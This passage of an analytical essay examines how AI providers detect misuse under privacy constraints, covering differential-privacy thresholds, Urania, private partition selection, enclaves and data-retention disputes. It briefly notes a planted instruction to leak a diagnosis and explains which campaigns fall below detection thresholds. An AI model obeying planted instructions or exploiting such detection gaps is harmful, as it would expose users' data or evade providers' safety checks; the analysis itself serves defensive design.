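Even without added noise, the number of accounts asking about a topic changes from day to day. If an average of 1,200 accounts ask each day and they decide independently, the count has a standard deviation of about √1,200, or 35. The table compares this with the standard deviation after the provider adds noise.

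| Accounts on a normal day | Ordinary variation | With noise at ε = 1 | With noise at ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 37.4 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 14.5 |

Suppose the analyst investigates any rise of more than three standard deviations. In the larger topic, a campaign needs about 104 accounts to be noticed, whether or not noise is added at ε = 1. A scam run from forty accounts would therefore go unnoticed even without the noise. In the smaller topic, the same scam would stand out clearly at ε = 1 but narrowly escape notice at ε = 0.1.

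Real traffic varies more than this, because users don't decide independently. Tax questions at Anthropic rose eightfold before the US deadline, and any realistic amount of privacy noise would be tiny next to that increase. Differential privacy therefore does little to limit what an analyst can learn from a count on a broad subject. It is much more limiting when the analyst looks for small groups, which is often where campaigns are easiest to see.

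### Urania

Counting works when the provider already has a list of topics. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google Research that groups chatbot conversations and writes a summary of each group, as Clio does, but with a formal guarantee. It has four steps:

1. **Embed.** As in Clio, the system turns a summary of each conversation into an embedding.
2. **Cluster.** A private version of k-means returns only the centres of the clusters, with noise built in. The system then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre.
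3. **Choose keywords.** The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that seem too small. In the others, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
4. **Describe.** A model writes the summary from these keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

If somebody plants an instruction to reveal a diagnosis, it never reaches the model in the last step. The guarantee also holds if the model in the third step does not work as intended, because each conversation can still add at most five keywords to the noisy counts.

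The main drawback is that some topics are lost. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private imitation of Clio on a public collection of chats. They measured the share of topics in the non-private summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The total ε in the table includes 1 for estimating cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest factor for one conversation | Topics covered |
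| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 8% |

Even the setting labelled "high" gives much weaker privacy than ε = 1, and it loses more than nine topics in ten. These factors are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less. But the settings that keep most topics formally guarantee very little privacy.

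The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at very low privacy to about 300 at high privacy. Between the two weakest privacy settings, the number of summaries dropped by only 11% while topic coverage dropped by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. If it tends to leave out rare kinds, small campaigns would be among the first to be missed.

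When a language model compared individual summaries, it preferred Urania's to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time. But when it rated them separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so even the preferred summaries were poor. A good summary of a common subject also doesn't help an analyst who needs to know about an uncommon one.

The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone with twenty conversations in the data gets a total ε twenty times as high. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. Google has nevertheless used the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) builds on Urania to study what people ask Google's models to do with images, which are among the most private things they upload.

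### Finding phrases that nobody listed in advance

A fixed list of 200 keywords won't contain a propagandist's new hashtag. The provider can't simply publish noisy counts for every phrase in the data either, because including an unusual phrase would show that somebody had typed it.

*Private partition selection* limits how many phrases each account can contribute. It counts the accounts that used each phrase, adds noise to the count, and publishes only the phrases whose noisy count passes a threshold. The threshold is high enough that a phrase from a single account almost never passes.

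Suppose each account contributes one phrase, ε is 1, and the provider accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of publishing a phrase that only one account used. In a simple version with Laplace noise, the threshold T has to satisfy

½ × e^−(T − 1) ≤ 0.000000001,

which gives a T of about 21. A hashtag from forty accounts would almost certainly pass, and one from five accounts almost certainly would not.

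If each account can contribute five phrases, the analyst is more likely to catch the one that reveals the coordination. But one person could then affect five counts, so the noise has to be five times as large and the threshold rises to about 109, which is too high to detect the forty accounts. The provider has to choose between looking at more of what each account wrote and finding smaller groups.

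Liu and colleagues used partition selection to build keyword lists from the conversations. At the same level of privacy, topic coverage was 59% with a list that started from keywords chosen by a language model and 46% with one that started from word frequencies.

A campaign may stand out only in a combination of features, such as new accounts that all use one phrase and one network. *SHIP* (2026), a comparison of methods with strict guarantees, notes that earlier work mostly discovers categories for one attribute at a time and publishes a separate noisy count for each. From these counts, an analyst would learn that a phrase was common and that many accounts were new, but not whether the new accounts were using the phrase.

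### Protecting only the innocent

Ordinary differential privacy protects both scammers and bystanders. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proposes a guarantee that covers only people who are not targets. Its examples of targets are terrorists and people with an infectious disease, whom an agency wants to find by following contacts without exposing everyone else's contacts.

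The method assumes that the agency can investigate any person and learn whether they are a target, but can afford only a limited number of investigations. It works through a network of contacts:

1. Start from one known target and investigate that person's contacts. Whenever one of them turns out to be a target, investigate their contacts too, until no new targets appear.
2. To find a separate group, count how many contacts each remaining person has in common with the known targets. Add noise to these counts and investigate people in order, highest first, until another target turns up.
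3. Start again from that target.

The output is a list of confirmed targets. The first step needs no noise, because it finds every target connected to the first target through other targets, regardless of innocent people's contacts. Only the jumps to new groups use up privacy. If each jump uses ε of the privacy budget, finding k groups uses (k − 1) × ε, however many people the agency investigates.

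*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), a preprint, describes tests with an artificial set of targets on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked when they had appeared together. Each jump in the private search added 1/20 to the privacy loss. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search did almost as well as a search without noise. In that case, an innocent person's data could change the chance of any outcome by a factor of only about 1.17. When the targets formed many small groups, both searches found few of them.

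This resembles account enforcement, where a provider often starts from a known account and outsiders can see some of the provider's bans. Those bans might reveal something about the banned accounts' innocent contacts. At 1/20 per jump, finding the 100 campaigns in the earlier base-rate example would bring the factor to about 141. That is weak privacy protection, but the provider would have the names of the accounts, which ordinary differential privacy doesn't allow.

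The method assumes that every investigation gives the right answer, but providers sometimes ban innocent customers, as Anthropic did with the staff of Belo. The method gives no protection to an innocent person who is mistaken for a target.

It also assumes that nobody can see an investigation happening. This is true when staff read stored records, but a user who is asked for identity documents learns that something has aroused suspicion. Kearns and colleagues say that their model doesn't fit investigations that others can observe.

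The most serious objection is that the guarantee limits only what outsiders can infer from the list of targets and doesn't stop staff from reading innocent people's conversations. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could meet their definition perfectly by investigating the entire population, because the result would then not depend on anyone's contacts. They treat unseen investigations as a separate loss of privacy, which they call "intrusion", and adding noise can lead to more of these investigations. The method would therefore suit a provider worried about what its bans reveal, but wouldn't satisfy a user who objects to having their conversations read.

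### Analysis inside secure hardware

Secure hardware deals with that objection more directly. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its memory even from the computer's owner. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the exact program it is running. A customer's software can check this statement before handing over the key that decrypts the conversations.

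A provider could use an enclave to run a program that compares prompts across accounts for a month and lists forty suspicious accounts by number, without showing anyone the text. Differential privacy would rule out that list because it limits what a result reveals about any individual. An enclave limits who can see the data, but the program determines what the result reveals. Users therefore need someone they trust to inspect the program, and they depend on the enclave's chip having no exploitable flaws.

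Mistakes are also hard to correct when the text is hidden. At a precision of 8%, more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent, and a reviewer would normally read the conversations to find out which. If the reviewer isn't allowed to read them, the provider has to act on the program's score or ask the customer to check.

OpenAI has announced a system with similar aims, called Private Safety Processing. It scans conversations stored on the customer's servers, or stored in encrypted form on OpenAI's, and reports only a label for the type of activity. It is meant to catch, for example, someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). When OpenAI announced the system, it had not explained how software could read data that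 its staff could not, though an enclave would be one way to do this.

### What remains when the provider deletes the text

With zero data retention, the provider can still check metadata for shared payment details and coordinated timing. Anthropic says it uses metadata to identify accounts that belong to proxy networks. Metadata may be enough for resale cases, because resale breaks the rules whatever the customers ask.

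Metadata is much weaker evidence of what someone is doing, especially when the requests come through a stolen key. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. According to Anthropic, the hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets. An owner might have noticed unfamiliar requests in the logs, but a provider with only metadata would have seen only that a customer's use had grown.

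The provider can also examine the text before deleting it. A classifier can block a dangerous request or answer immediately, and the provider can keep the classifier's scores, which allow some comparison over time. If someone rewords a forbidden request 300 times in an hour, a count of blocked requests will show it without any stored text.

A counter doesn't help when every request looks harmless. The provider could also store a short list of MinHash numbers for each prompt and later use them to find near-copies across accounts. But anyone who guesses a prompt can compute its numbers and check for a match, so a bank or law firm might reasonably regard the list as a record of its prompts.

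Immediate checks can also detect only what the provider thought to look for at the time. If investigators learn in October that a campaign used a particular hashtag, they can't search for it in conversations deleted in September. They can check new conversations for it, which may detect the campaign if it is still running.

### How long providers keep conversations

The table shows the main arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

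| Arrangement | Who holds the text | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API, by default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Zero data retention at either company | Nobody, once the model has answered | Not stored |
| Flagged chats in Anthropic's consumer products | Anthropic | Up to two years |
| Anthropic's rule for its most capable models, from 9 June | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Anthropic's planned replacement | The customer, if it chooses | A rolling window |

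The June rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. After organisations with zero data retention objected, Anthropic announced the replacement in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It promised eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable 5 and 5.1 models until the replacement was ready, and planned to introduce the replacement in phases from the autumn.

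Anthropic described a three-week attack that used a stolen API key. With a 30-day limit on storing conversations, the full record of that attack would still exist if someone noticed it on the last day. If a tip arrived two weeks after the attack ended, the conversations from the first days would already be deleted.

### The dispute over retention

Anthropic's strongest published case for keeping data involves biology. In September it reported that the covert platform it had banned in May served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform sent their requests through computers in the United States to get round regional blocks, and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. After the ban, its users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic concluded that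 safe access to such capabilities requires checks on users' identities and the "rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

The case supports this only in part. The investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. That check was immediate and required no stored text. The rest of the investigation is better evidence for retention. The platform's developers had used Claude outside the zero-retention service for their own programming, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform. If they had been more careful, Anthropic might have found far less.

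In a case from Moscow, a procurement manager used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers through other countries. Anthropic says that such cases are hard to detect because each price request, tender document and supplier search looks mundane. Together, they revealed the scheme. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way round European trade controls, and a classifier could have caught one of those without seeing the other requests.

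So immediate checks catch more than you would expect from the argument for retention, but they depend on the operator revealing something in a single conversation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to demand retention. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company said the June rule would be unpopular with customers and posed "real risks to our business success".

The customers objected mostly because of their legal duties. Businesses told Anthropic that if another company holds their data, they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. A bank can't let a reviewer at Anthropic read such material, even to look for hackers. CX Today attributed Anthropic's retreat to this pushback.

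Deleting conversations protects against privacy risks that formal guarantees for published statistics don't remove. Once a conversation is deleted, thieves can't steal it, courts can't demand it, and staff can't misuse it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these risks persist under formal guarantees because the original conversations remain on the provider's computers. In addition, almost everyone whose conversations are retained is innocent. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, the provider has to store the conversations of 9,999 other accounts to keep that one's.

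Anthropic's replacement is meant to satisfy both sides. The customer can keep the conversations in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen key. The software sends any flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

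This should work well for a stolen key, because the owner can tell its own software's requests from a thief's. It is less suited to campaigns spread across companies. If each customer's conversations stay in that customer's cloud, it is harder to notice that forty organisations are sending variations of one prompt, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its software can compare conversations across customers. A flag also doesn't help if it goes to the wrong person. A reseller that passed as an ordinary business would receive the warnings about its own customers and could use them to learn what Anthropic detects.
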